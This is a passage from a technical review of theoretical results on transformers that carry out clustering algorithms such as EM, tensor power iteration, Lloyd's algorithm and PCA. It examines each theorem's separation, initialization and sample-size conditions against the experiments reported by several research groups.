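Token 4 contains the point $2.1$. Its score with tokens 1 and 3 is $\log\tfrac12-2.1-\tfrac12=-3.29$, and its score with tokens 2 and 4 is $\log\tfrac12+2.1-\tfrac12=0.91$. The softmax turns these into attention weights of 0.007 and 0.493. Adding the two copies of each mean gives responsibilities of 0.015 and 0.985. The other tokens do the same for their own points, and the second attention layer rescales the responsibilities into weights for the new mean. For the right-hand component the numbers are:

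| Token | Point | Stored mean | Responsibility of the right-hand component | Weight in its new mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | −1 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 1 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −1 | 0.978 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.492 |

The weighted average of the points is 1.92. The same calculation gives $-1.93$ for the left-hand component, and the mixing weights stay within 0.001 of one half. A second iteration moves both means to within 0.003 of $-2$ and $2$, the averages of the two pairs.

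### What the theorem guarantees

So far this shows only that the layers imitate EM. The theorem goes further and bounds the distance between the transformer's output and the true parameters. Let $D$ be the largest error over all components, where the error of a component is either the distance between its estimated and true means or the relative error in its mixing weight, whichever is greater. Under conditions on the mixture, the starting guess and the sample size, Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with $2(L+1)$ layers achieves

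$$D\le a\beta^{L}+\frac{\epsilon_N}{1-\beta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $a$ lies between ½ and 1, and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. The first two layers bring $D$ below $a$. Each further pair multiplies what remains of the starting error by $\beta$, until only $\epsilon_N$ matters, which combines sampling error with the error of the approximate logarithms and squares.

Each layer needs at most two heads, regardless of the number of components. If $L$ grows in proportion to $\log N$ and the approximations are accurate enough, $D$ is of order $\sqrt{d/N}$, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed number of components with fixed weights. The average of a labelled cluster has an error of the same order, so no method could improve on this rate. If every iteration halves the error, matching the tenfold smaller error that a hundred times more data allows takes only three or four more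 iterations, or six to eight more layers.

The theorem, however, allows the feed-forward networks to have weights exponentially large in $K_0R_{\max}(R_{\max}+d_0)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest distance between two means or the length of the longest mean, whichever is greater. The weights can be this large because the logarithm is very steep near zero, and well-separated clusters produce extremely small responsibilities. When two means are 107 apart, one component's responsibility for a point at the other's mean is about $e^{-5700}$, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

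In practice, one could set every responsibility below one in a million to one in a million. For two clusters of 64 points each at a separation of 107, this would move the means by only about 0.0001, and the 50 units per component would be enough for the logarithms.

The proof also bounds approximation errors loosely. It bounds the change in each of the $N$ attention weights separately and adds up the bounds, so the permitted error in a logarithm shrinks as $N^{-3/2}$. But if every score is off by at most $\varepsilon$, every softmax weight changes by a factor between $e^{-2\varepsilon}$ and $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and the changes add up to at most about $2\varepsilon$ for any $N$. An error of 0.01 in the logarithms would then shift a mean by roughly a tenth of the sampling error in a cluster of 26 points. A practical version of the construction could therefore be much smaller than the one in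 the theorem.

### Clusters more than a hundred standard deviations apart

The conditions on the mixture are harder to live with. The smallest distance between two means must satisfy

$$R_{\min}\ge C\sqrt{\log(\rho K)},\qquad C\ge128$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the largest mixing weight to the smallest. For equal weights this requires a separation of 107 standard deviations with two components, 134 with three and 162 with five. TGMM's experiments draw the means from the cube $[-5,5]^d$, which limits how far apart they can be:

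| Dimension | Typical distance between two means | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 8 | 12 | 28 |
| 32 | 23 | 57 |
| 128 | 46 | 113 |

No task with three or more components can meet the condition in any of these dimensions. A two-component task could meet it only in 128 dimensions, with nearly equal weights and means in almost opposite corners of the cube. The theorem therefore covers practically none of the tasks on which Chen and colleagues measured TGMM's robustness to new sample sizes and distributions, although they say that it holds under "mild regularity conditions" and aligns with that robustness.

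The condition comes from *The EM Algorithm gives Sample-Optimality for Learning Mixtures of Well-Separated Gaussians* (Kwon and Caramanis, 2020), whose own constant is at least 64. In the proof, a sample is good if the E-step gives it nearly the right responsibilities, and bad otherwise. For two components at distance $R$ with unit variance, a point is good with probability at least $1-5e^{-R^2/64}$. At a separation of 107, the bad samples are negligible. At 5.8, the typical distance in the plane, $5e^{-R^2/64}$ is about 3, so the bound is useless, even though only about 0.2 per cent of the points from two such clusters lie closer to the wrong mean.

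Much of the gap is therefore due to loose constants. Segol and Nadler (2021), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Learning Gaussian Mixture Models*, remark that earlier researchers made no particular effort to optimise these constants. For equal weights and a starting point as close as the one Chen and colleagues assume, Segol and Nadler require a separation of only $10.3\sqrt{\log K+6.6}$, which is about 28 for two components and 30 for five. A version of the theorem with their constants would cover nearly all the 128-dimensional tasks but few of the others. It would also have to handle unknown mixing weights, since Segol and Nadler assume the weights are known.

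The growth with $\sqrt{\log K}$, however, can't be improved much. Kwon and Caramanis cite a proof that below this order of separation, every method needs a number of samples that grows faster than any polynomial in $K$.

### The start has to come from somewhere

The input must also include an accurate starting guess, with every mean within $R_{\min}/16$ of the true mean and every weight off by at most half its true value.

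This would be a demanding requirement for TGMM's tasks. A sixteenth of the typical distance between two means is about $0.26\sqrt d$. The average of $n$ points from one cluster has a typical error of $\sqrt{d/n}$, so in any dimension, a start this accurate is about as good as averaging 15 correctly labelled points per cluster. With 128 points and five components, a cluster has only about 26 points, so most of the estimation would already have been done in producing the start.

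Segol and Nadler allow the starting estimate of each mean to be off by almost half the distance to the nearest other mean, though their result requires more separation as the start gets worse. They also show that this limit can't be raised, because at exactly half the distance EM fails on some mixtures even with infinite data. The theorem still requires some condition on the start because of the bad local maxima that Jin and colleagues found.

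In the dimensions that TGMM uses, it is easy to find a good starting point for EM on the mixtures the theorem does cover. If clusters are at least 107 standard deviations apart and the dimension is at most 128, one can find a point in each cluster by picking any point, then repeatedly picking the point farthest from those already chosen. Kwon and Caramanis prove that starting estimates within a quarter of the distance between means become good enough for EM after one round of k-means, and the chosen points are well within that range. The difficult cases are mixtures with many components in many dimensions, where $\sqrt{\log K}$ is small compared with the spread of a cluster. In 2020, Kwon and Caramanis wrote that it was unknown whether any method could learn these mixtures with polynomial time and data.

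The requirement on the sample size has an odd feature. It includes the inequality

$$\frac{\tilde c}{(1-a)\,\pi_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{R_{\max}\max(R_{\max},d)\,\log(24K/\delta)}{N}}<\tfrac12\big(a-\tfrac12\big)$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest mixing weight and $\tilde c$ is an unspecified constant. Once $R_{\max}$ exceeds $d$, the necessary $N$ grows with its square. Moving the clusters apart makes the guarantee harder to obtain, although it makes the problem easier. If $\tilde c$ were 1, two equally weighted components at a separation of 107 would need more than 300 million points for a 5 per cent chance of failure.

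Segol and Nadler had objected to the quadratic dependence on $R_{\max}$ in earlier analyses of EM and reduced it to a logarithmic one. In the proof by Chen and colleagues, the first iteration reintroduces the quadratic dependence. Kwon and Caramanis avoid it completely, but their variant of EM uses a fresh batch of points in every iteration, whereas the transformer reuses the same points.

These conditions concern only how far the estimate is from the truth. The layers carry out EM steps on any reasonable set of points, from any start, so they also fail where EM fails. In the earlier example with clusters at 0, 10 and 100, the transformer would stay stuck just as EM does. The construction therefore cannot explain why TGMM has a lower error than EM when there are more than two components.

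### The spectral method's moments

*Learning mixtures of spherical Gaussians* (Hsu and Kakade, 2012) gave an efficient version of the spectral method that needs no minimum separation between components. It requires spherical noise and linearly independent means, so the number of components cannot exceed the dimension of the data.

The noise in a point $x$ adds the identity matrix to the average of $xx^\top$, so subtracting it leaves a matrix that depends only on the weights and means:

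$$M_2=\mathbb E[xx^\top]-I=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mu_k\mu_k^\top$$

This matrix does not determine the means. Two equally weighted components at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give $M_2=\tfrac12I$, but so do components at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The third moment distinguishes them. It is a three-way array, or cubic tensor, whose entries are averages of products of three coordinates. With $a\otimes b\otimes c$ for the array with entries $a_ib_jc_l$, and $e_j$ for the unit vector along coordinate $j$, the corrected third moment is

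$$M_3=\mathbb E[x\otimes x\otimes x]-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb E\big[x\otimes e_j\otimes e_j+e_j\otimes x\otimes e_j+e_j\otimes e_j\otimes x\big]=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mu_k\otimes\mu_k\otimes\mu_k$$

In practice, averages over the sample take the place of the expectations.

The next operation, whitening, changes coordinates so that the components point in perpendicular directions. Take the $K$ nonzero eigenvalues of $M_2$ and their eigenvectors, write $M_2=UDU^\top$, and let $W=UD^{-1/2}$. Then $W^\top M_2W=I$. It follows that the vectors $v_k=\sqrt{\pi_k}\,W^\top\mu_k$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Applying $W$ to all three sides of $M_3$ gives

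$$T=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,v_k\otimes v_k\otimes v_k,\qquad\lambda_k=\frac1{\sqrt{\pi_k}}$$

Once the pairs $(\lambda_k,v_k)$ are available, the parameters follow from $\pi_k=\lambda_k^{-2}$ and $\mu_k=\lambda_kUD^{1/2}v_k$.

### Tensor power iteration

To find one of the directions $v_k$, the method starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with

$$T(I,v,v)=\sum_{j,m}v_jv_m\,T_{:,j,m}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,(v_k^\top v)^2\,v_k$$

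rescaled to length 1. In this expression $T_{:,j,m}$ is the column of the array at positions $j$ and $m$. If $c_k$ is the coordinate of $v$ along $v_k$, one step replaces $c_k$ with $\lambda_kc_k^2$. Squaring widens any gap between the coordinates, so the direction with the largest initial value of $\lambda_k|c_k|$ soon dominates.

Suppose two components have weights 0.64 and 0.36. Then $\lambda_1=1.25$ and $\lambda_2=1.667$. From a start of $(0.6,0.8)$, the products $\lambda_kc_k$ are 0.75 and 1.33, so the vector turns towards the second direction. Without the rescaling, the steps are:

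| Step | Coordinate along $v_1$ | Coordinate along $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 5.99 |
| 4 | 0.0080 | 59.9 |
| 5 | 0.00008 | 5,973 |

After three steps the vector is within one degree of $v_2$. But its length grows without bound, because $\lambda_kc_k$ after $t$ steps equals its starting value raised to the power $2^t$. At the ninth step the length becomes too large for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. A starting vector half as long, $(0.3,0.4)$, would also turn towards $v_2$ but shrink towards zero.

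This matters because the transformer constructed by Chen and colleagues leaves out the rescaling. Approximating the division requires a lower bound on the length of $T(I,v,v)$, and they know of none. The omission is less damaging when the number of steps is small. Multiplying $v$ by a constant multiplies $T(I,v,v)$ by the square of that constant without changing its direction, so one could run a few steps and rescale once at the end. Some rescaling is still unavoidable, because the method computes $\lambda_k$ by applying the tensor to a vector of length 1.

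### One head for each coordinate

The input to this second construction is the tensor $T$ itself and a starting vector $v$, encoded as $d$ tokens, one for each value of the index $j$. Token $j$ holds the columns $T_{:,j,m}$ for all $m$ ($d^2$ entries), a copy of $v$, the indicator vector $e_j$, and the constants 1 and $d$.

A preliminary attention layer uses $e_j$ to pick out coordinate $j$ of the vector and writes $d\,v_j$ into token $j$. The main layer then has $d+1$ heads. Head $m$, for $m$ from 1 to $d$, has the query $v_m$, the key $d\,v_j$ and the value $T_{:,j,m}$. This kind of attention divides by the number of tokens instead of applying a softmax, so the factor $d$ cancels and the head contributes

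$$\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}v_m\,(d\,v_j)\,T_{:,j,m}=\sum_{j=1}^{d}v_mv_j\,T_{:,j,m}$$

Adding the heads' outputs computes the sum over $m$, which gives $T(I,v,v)$. The last head subtracts the old $v$, which would otherwise remain in the token.

In the two-component example, with coordinates along $v_1$ and $v_2$, only two columns of the tensor are nonzero. Token 1 holds $T_{:,1,1}=(1.25,0)$, and token 2 holds $T_{:,2,2}=(0,1.667)$. The first head adds $0.6\times0.6\times1.25=0.45$ to the first coordinate, and the second adds $0.8\times0.8\times1.667=1.07$ to the second. The third head subtracts $(0.6,0.8)$, which leaves the vector shown in the table's first step.

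Chen and colleagues state the result for attention that replaces each score $u$ with $\max(u,0)$, but write out the proof for linear attention. With the modified scores, handling negative products takes two heads instead of one, using the identity $u=\max(u,0)-\max(-u,0)$. This raises the number of heads from $d+1$ to $2d+1$. Each iteration uses two layers, as in the EM construction.

They describe the change from softmax as a technical convenience and cite studies in which the two kinds of attention perform comparably. But the choice matters more for these proofs, because the EM construction depends on weights that sum to one, while the tensor construction depends on products that can take any size. Neither proof carries over directly to the other kind of attention, and TGMM uses softmax throughout.

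Whitening makes the tensor small enough to be manageable. Each index then takes only $K$ values, so five components need five tokens with 25 tensor entries each and six heads (eleven with the modified scores). The construction leaves out most of the spectral method. To run all of it, a transformer would have to compute $M_2$ and $M_3$ from the points and find the eigenvectors for the whitening. It would then have to run the iteration from several random vectors, keep the best result, subtract $\lambda_kv_k\otimes v_k\otimes v_k$ from the tensor and start again for the next component. Chen and colleagues leave approximating the full algorithm to future work.

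## Assigning points to clusters with Lloyd's algorithm

In February 2025, three months before Chen and colleagues proved their results about estimating parameters, He and colleagues studied how transformers can assign points to clusters. For each of the $N$ points, their transformer outputs $K$ numbers between 0 and 1, ideally 1 for the point's own cluster and 0 for the others. In their proof, they construct a transformer that approximates Lloyd's algorithm.

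### One iteration, layer by layer

Token $i$ holds the point $x_i$, a one-hot vector of length $K$ marking its current cluster, the constant 1, and some blank space. The first $K$ tokens also hold the current centres.

The centre update, called the "expectation step" in the paper, takes one attention layer. The token that holds centre $k$ gives a score of $2\log N$ to every member of cluster $k$ and 0 to every other point, and exponentiation turns these scores into $N^2$ and 1. If 50 of 200 points belong to the cluster, the other 150 together get less than 0.01 per cent of the attention, so the output is almost exactly the cluster's mean.

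The other $N-K$ tokens should receive nothing, but softmax weights have to sum to one, so those tokens receive the average of all the points. A second head subtracts this average, but as written it also subtracts it from the $K$ new centres. The proof gives the resulting error as order $1/N$, which is true only if the data are centred at zero. With two equal clusters at 0 and 10, the centres come out at $-5$ and $5$, so a point at 0 is equally far from both. A simple fix is to subtract the same average from the points, which makes every distance correct again.

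Finding the nearest centre takes most of the depth:

1. Feed-forward layers copy each point $K$ times into the blank space. Each copy takes two layers, one for the positive part and one for the negative part.
2. Attention layers subtract centre $k$ from copy $k$.
3. Further heads replace each difference with its length, $\lVert x_i-\hat\mu_k\rVert$.
4. A softmax with a scale proportional to $\log N$ turns the $K$ lengths into an approximate choice of one cluster.

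He et al. print the last step without a minus sign, which would pick the farthest centre. Even with the correct sign, a point almost equally far from two centres is assigned partly to each. With $N=200$ points and a scale of $2\log N\approx10.6$, a point at distances 2.0 and 2.1 from two centres gets weights of 0.74 and 0.26. The error in their lemma depends on the gap between the two distances, but they leave the gap out when they apply the lemma.

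Their first theorem says that $\tau$ iterations take $\tau(3+3K)$ layers, and that the output differs from that of Lloyd's algorithm by at most the order of

$$\tau\,C^d\left(\sqrt K\,\max_k\lVert\hat\mu_k\rVert\,\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+\frac1N\right)$$

where $M$ is the number of heads and $C$ an unspecified constant. Ten iterations with four clusters need 150 layers. The heads are there because softmax attention does not compute lengths directly, so the proof approximates them with sums of many softmaxes. If $C$ were 2, pushing $C^d\sqrt{\log M/M}$ below 0.01 in ten dimensions would take about 280 billion heads. A second version of the theorem adds layers of attention without the softmax, which shrinks the $1/N$ term to $N^{-100}$ but leaves the factor $C^d$ in place.

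The theorem also assumes $K<d$. It therefore excludes four clusters in a plane, much as the spectral method does.

### How small the clustering error can get

However good the method, some points from overlapping clusters will end up with the wrong label. For two clusters at distance $\Delta$ with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a point lands on the wrong side when its noise along the line between the centres exceeds $\Delta/2$. The standard tail bound for a Gaussian puts the probability of this at no more than

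$$\exp\!\left(-\frac12\Big(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\Big)^2\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

For large separations, this is also the lowest error any method can reach, up to a factor of $1+o(1)$ in the exponent, where $\Delta$ is now the distance between the two closest centres. Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and Its Variants*, proved that Lloyd's algorithm, from a suitable start, reaches an optimal, exponentially small error after $O(\log n)$ iterations, where $n$ is the sample size. He et al. build on that guarantee and add the errors that the transformer contributes.

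One of those errors comes from training on a finite number of tasks, $n$. More heads approximate Lloyd's algorithm better, with an error that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt M$, but they also add parameters to fit, and the bound on the excess error on new tasks grows as $\sqrt{M/n}$. The two balance at $M=\sqrt n$, where both are $n^{-1/4}$. (The proof sets $M=n^{1/4}$ instead, which would give only $n^{-1/8}$.) The final bound is of the order of

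$$\exp\!\left(-(1+o(1))\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)+\sqrt K\,C^d\,n^{-1/4}+N^{-3/2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. To match the first term, $n$ must be about $\exp(\Delta^2/2\sigma^2)$:

| Separation $\Delta/\sigma$ | Error limit | Exact error for two equal clusters with known centres | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.023 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.0013 | 66 million |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 79 trillion |

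The formula gets the exponent right but overstates the error, by a factor of six at a separation of 4. The number of tasks needed rises steeply with separation because the target gets stricter, even though the clusters get easier to tell apart. A fixed training term of 0.01 would require 100 million tasks at any separation, compared with the 64 million TGMM was trained on. All these counts leave out $C^d$. If $C$ were 2, ten dimensions would multiply each of them by $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

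The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta-5/n-2e^{-\Delta/\sigma}$, and beyond a separation of about 7 the last term is larger than the error limit. It also requires more than $4\log n+1$ iterations, where $n$ is again the number of training tasks. For four clusters and 66 million tasks, that means 73 iterations and nearly 1,100 layers. This use of $n$ looks like a slip in notation, since Lu and Zhou use $n$ for the sample size. If $n$ is instead the number of points, here 200, the requirement falls to 23 iterations and 345 layers.

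The bound also applies to the network with the lowest possible training loss, though He and colleagues acknowledge that stochastic gradient descent may not find that network.

The transformer's input already contains a starting guess for the $K$ centres and for the assignment of every point. He and colleagues compute this guess by projecting the data onto its $K$ leading eigenvectors and clustering the projections with k-means++, a version of k-means that spreads out its starting centres. A classical method has therefore clustered the data once before the transformer sees it, and the proof covers only the improvement of that first answer. They list removing the starting guess as future work.

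### What the trained networks did

The experiments give the transformer only the points, without a starting guess. Most use a small transformer with 3 layers, 2 heads and a width of 64, which He and colleagues train for 300 steps on the true labels. The loss is the cross-entropy under the best renaming of the clusters, so the arbitrary cluster names don't affect it. Every cluster has 50 points, except in a test of unequal sizes, and each plotted result averages ten runs with 512 test sets each.

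They score the clusterings in two ways. The adjusted Rand index counts how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of points belongs together, corrected so that random labels score 0 on average and perfect labels score 1. Normalised mutual information measures how much information the two clusterings share, with a maximum of 1. Renaming the clusters changes neither score.

They varied the distance between centres, the dimension, the amount of training data, the number of clusters and the balance of cluster sizes. They plotted the scores and concluded that the trends match the theory and that trained transformers "can be a strong alternative to Lloyd's algorithm".

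These experiments only weakly support the theorems. One iteration of the construction takes 15 layers with four clusters, but the trained network has only three layers. Chen and colleagues likewise object that experiments on such a small transformer do not validate the theory. The tasks are also far from the regime of the bounds. In the tests of dimension and number of clusters, the closest centres are 5 apart and the noise variance is between 10 and 20, so the separation is only 1.1 to 1.6. At that separation, the error limit is between 0.73 and 0.86, about what random guessing among four equal clusters would give.

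In one experiment, He and colleagues compared depth with iterations directly, using six clusters in ten dimensions. They trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers and ran Lloyd's algorithm with a limit of 1 to 6 iterations. But they trained each model for 500 steps per layer, so the 3-layer model had 1,500 steps and the 20-layer model had 10,000. If the deeper models do better, the extra training could be the reason. The transformers could also learn that every cluster has exactly 50 points, which Lloyd's algorithm cannot use. He and colleagues do not say how many restarts they gave Lloyd's algorithm, which matters for the same reason as it did with EM.

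The experiments show that a small network can learn through supervised training to sort unlabelled points into clusters, but they give little reason to think that it does so by Lloyd's algorithm.

### Shorter constructions

Chen and colleagues claim three improvements over this proof. The number of layers in their construction is proportional to the number of iterations, with no factor of $K$. The number of heads is constant, and the error grows polynomially with the dimension instead of exponentially.

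The first two claims are correct. Finding the nearest centre doesn't require computing the length $\lVert x_i-\mu_k\rVert$, because the inner-product scores of the EM construction, without the mixing weights, rank the centres in the same order. The copying, the subtraction and the many heads are therefore unnecessary. The third claim is true of the error, but both theorems allow weights that grow exponentially with the dimension. The theorem of Chen and colleagues also requires a separation above 100. One theorem bounds parameter error and the other bounds wrong assignments, so neither bound implies the other.

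Later work made the construction for Lloyd's algorithm much shorter still. Clarkson, Horesh and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms*, run one exact iteration per layer. They keep points and centres in separate sets of tokens. A point's token is $(x_i,y_i)$, where $y_i$ is a blank label of $K$ entries, and a centre's token is $(c_k,e_k)$, where $e_k$ has a 1 in position $k$. Each layer then does four things:

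- Every point attends to the centres with the score $-\gamma\lVert x_i-c_k\rVert^2$. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, all the attention goes to the nearest centre, and the point copies its label $e_k$.
- Every point attends to the points, which at infinite $\gamma$ means itself, and subtracts its old label.
- Every centre attends to the points with the score $e_k^\top y_i$. The points with label $k$ tie for the highest score, so the centre receives their plain average.
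- Every centre attends to itself and subtracts its old position.

The infinite $\gamma$ is an idealisation, but in the illustrated example, a transformer with $\gamma=10^4$ and ten layers matched Lloyd's algorithm at every iteration on five clusters in a plane. Scores based on distance are also unusual, but a second theorem gives the same result using ordinary inner products and a feed-forward block.

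*Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster* (Park, Clarkson and colleagues, October 2026) shortens the labels by writing the cluster number in binary, which cuts the width from $d+K$ to $d+\lceil\log_2K\rceil$. These labels can be matched by distance, which is zero only when two labels are identical. Inner products no longer work, because 011 has an inner product of 2 with both itself and 111. In 32 dimensions with 1,000 clusters, the binary version ran 12 times faster and used 69 per cent less memory, but with six clusters it was slightly slower.

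| | He and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Clarkson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Lloyd's | EM | Lloyd's |
| Layers per iteration | $3+3K$ | 2 | 1 |
| Heads | grows as the error shrinks | at most 2 per layer | 1 per attention operation |
| Error in approximating or estimating | exponential in $d$ | polynomial in $d$ | none, for infinite $\gamma$ |
| Starting guess in the input | yes | yes | yes |

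The factor $C^d$ and the growing number of heads therefore come from one particular proof and are not evidence of how hard Lloyd's algorithm is for a transformer. All three constructions still need an initialization supplied by some other method.

Clarkson and colleagues also trained their architecture and report that it clustered new tasks better than Lloyd's algorithm by a significant margin. If so, the trained weights differ from the hand-built ones, which can only match Lloyd's algorithm. Park and colleagues trained single-layer models on a smoothed version of the k-means objective, with a separate model for each dimension and number of clusters. When the dimension was small, the binary version took longer to converge than the older one, but both eventually performed equally well.

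### Two clusters without a starting guess

The same group had already avoided the initialization problem for two clusters in *Learning Spectral Methods by Transformers* (He, Cao and colleagues, January 2025). The paper begins with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. These are the leading eigenvectors of $XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the data points.

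The classical power method is the matrix counterpart of tensor power iteration. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $XX^\top$ and rescales it to find the leading eigenvector, then removes that direction from the matrix and starts again. The transformer's first part computes $XX^\top$ from the points, its middle part uses two layers per iteration, and its last part removes each eigenvector once it is found. The theorem gives $2\tau+4m+1$ layers for $m$ eigenvectors. Since the eigenvectors are found one after another, that count seems to work only if $\tau$ is the total number of iterations for all of them.

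Here the network rescales the vector, a step that Chen and colleagues left out of their tensor construction. The bound on the number of heads needed for this step is proportional to $\lambda_1^d/\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue and $\epsilon$ is the accuracy. With $\lambda_1=5$ and $d=10$ dimensions, $\lambda_1^d$ alone is nearly ten million.

PCA solves the two-cluster problem because of the form of the covariance. For two equally weighted components with unit variance it is

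$$\Sigma=I+\tfrac14(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top$$

The leading eigenvector points from one mean to the other and has eigenvalue $1+\Delta^2/4$, while every other eigenvalue is 1. At a separation of $\Delta=4$ the ratio is 5 to 1, so each power iteration shrinks the vector's components along the other eigenvectors fivefold relative to its component along the leading one. The transformer then projects each point onto the resulting direction and assigns it to a cluster according to which side of the overall mean it falls on. The procedure takes $2\tau+7$ layers for $\tau$ power iterations, or 17 layers for five. To start, it needs only a random vector that is not nearly perpendicular to the leading eigenvector.

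The guarantee is much weaker than the one for Lloyd's algorithm. The clustering error is of order $(d\log^2N/N)^{1/3}$. With 100,000 points in ten dimensions, that is 0.24 if the constant is 1. The distance between the means must also grow as $\sqrt{\log(N/d)}$. Some such condition is unavoidable, because clusters at a fixed separation overlap, which keeps the error from falling to zero with any number of points. The error from training falls only as $n^{-1/7}$, where $n$ is the number of training tasks, so reducing that factor to 0.1 takes ten million tasks.

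In the PCA experiments, He and colleagues trained a 12-layer network to output four eigenvectors. The table gives the cosine similarity with the true ones, where 1 is perfect:

| Eigenvector | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, synthetic data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Power method, synthetic data | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Transformer, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.29 |

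The power method would score 1 if it ran to convergence, so its scores are low because it had too few iterations. In a related comparison, He and colleagues used the formula in their theorem to set the number of iterations from the network's depth, and took the results as a sign that the construction is tight. If a network beats the method at a similar depth, I would instead take that as a sign that the network computes something other than the power method.

 

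An eigenvector is defined only up to its sign, so the cosine loss penalises a network that returns $-v$ even though that answer is equally correct. Arbitrary component names cause the same problem. In some runs they avoided it by comparing the projection matrices $VV^\top$, which don't change when an eigenvector's sign flips.

They also compared softmax attention with the $\max(u,0)$ attention used in the proof. They call the two equivalent in practice, but the $\max(u,0)$ version did consistently better on the leading eigenvector, and its advantage grew with the dimension. This makes sense because the task relies on products of unrestricted size.

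The clustering experiments used the small 3-layer network again, first on synthetic pairs of clusters and then on Covertype, a data set of 581,012 patches of forest with 54 features and seven types of tree cover. Each Covertype input held 200 points, half from each of two cover types. The scores rose with the distance between the two class means and with the amount of training data. For a given distance, however, all the training inputs came from the same two cover types. If the test inputs did too, as the design suggests, the network could have learned what each type looks like and would not have needed to find clusters in its input.

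## Training an attention layer to cluster without any labels

Maulen-Soto and colleagues studied a single attention layer that learns from the points alone, unlike the transformers of Chen and colleagues and of He and colleagues. Each training input is a fresh sample of $L$ points from the same mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The two means, $\mu_0^\star$ and $\mu_1^\star$, have length 1 and are perpendicular, so they are $\sqrt2$ apart and the separation is $\sqrt2/\sigma$.

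### Two heads and a reconstruction loss

The layer has two linear attention heads, each with one trainable vector of length 1. The head with vector $\mu$ turns the point $x_i$ into

$$H_\mu(x_i)=\frac{2\lambda}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}(\mu^\top x_i)(\mu^\top x_j)\,x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed scale. The layer adds the outputs of the two heads. The sum runs over all the points, including $x_i$ itself, but there is no skip connection to carry $x_i$ straight to the output.

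Suppose there is no noise, $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=\mu_0^\star$. For a point in cluster 0, the product in the sum is 1 for every member of the same cluster and 0 for every other point. The sum is about $(L/2)\mu_0^\star$, which the factor $2/L$ scales to $\mu_0^\star$. For a point in cluster 1, the head returns zero. A second head with $\mu=\mu_1^\star$ returns $\mu_1^\star$ for points in cluster 1 and zero for points in cluster 0, so together the heads return every point's own centre.

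The training loss is the average squared distance between each point and the layer's output $T(x_i)$:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbb E\,\lVert x_i-T(x_i)\rVert^2$$

If the layer returned each point's centre, this loss would be the k-means error. But k-means allows only $K$ different outputs, and this loss doesn't enforce that limit, so a layer that copied its input would have a loss of zero. The layer is pushed to find structure because it is limited to two vectors.

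### Training finds a plane, and the start picks the centres

For noiseless data, Maulen-Soto and colleagues prove that projected gradient descent, which here rescales each vector to length 1 after every step, reaches the true centres up to sign. The sign is undetermined because $\mu$ appears twice in the formula for the head. The result holds for small enough steps and almost every starting point where the first vector is perpendicular to the second centre and the second vector is perpendicular to the first centre. Choosing such a starting point requires knowing the centres, and the researchers acknowledge that this may be impractical.

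The starting condition does a lot of the work. In matrix form the layer is

$$T(x)=2\lambda\,\hat M P\,x,\qquad \hat M=\frac1L\sum_{j}x_jx_j^\top,\qquad P=\mu_0\mu_0^\top+\mu_1\mu_1^\top$$

so the trained vectors affect the output only through $P$. If they are perpendicular, $P$ is the projection onto the plane they span, and any other perpendicular pair of unit vectors in that plane gives the same $P$. The true centres therefore have exactly the same loss as $(\mu_0^\star+\mu_1^\star)/\sqrt2$ and $(\mu_0^\star-\mu_1^\star)/\sqrt2$, or any other rotation. The paper's equations for the noiseless minima have precisely these pairs as their solutions. Minimising the loss identifies the plane of the centres but not the centres. The second moment in the spectral method has the same ambiguity.

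The special initialization removes the ambiguity because the only unit vectors in the plane that are perpendicular to $\mu_1^\star$ are $\pm\mu_0^\star$. Gradient descent preserves the condition, so it only has to rotate each vector until it lies in the plane.

The theorem for Gaussian clusters is similar, but it also requires that the two vectors start perpendicular to each other and that $\lambda$ stay below a bound that depends on $\sigma$ and $L$. For long inputs, the bound is $(1+4\sigma^2)/(1+5\sigma^2+6\sigma^4)$, which is 0.91 at $\sigma=0.3$ and 0.42 at $\sigma=1$.

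Later work supports the view that minimizing the loss finds directions of high variance. In *Attention-based PCA*, Maulen-Soto and Boyer (2026) trained attention layers on plain Gaussian data, which has no clusters. With both softmax and linear attention, the learned parameters aligned with the leading eigenvectors of the covariance.

### A penalty that separates the heads

To do without the special start, Maulen-Soto and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

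$$\rho\,\mathbb E\big[(\mu_0^\top x)^2(\mu_1^\top x)^2\big]$$

This also needs no labels. It is large when both heads respond to the same point. For a perpendicular pair in the right plane, rotated by an angle $\theta$ from the true centres, the expectation works out to

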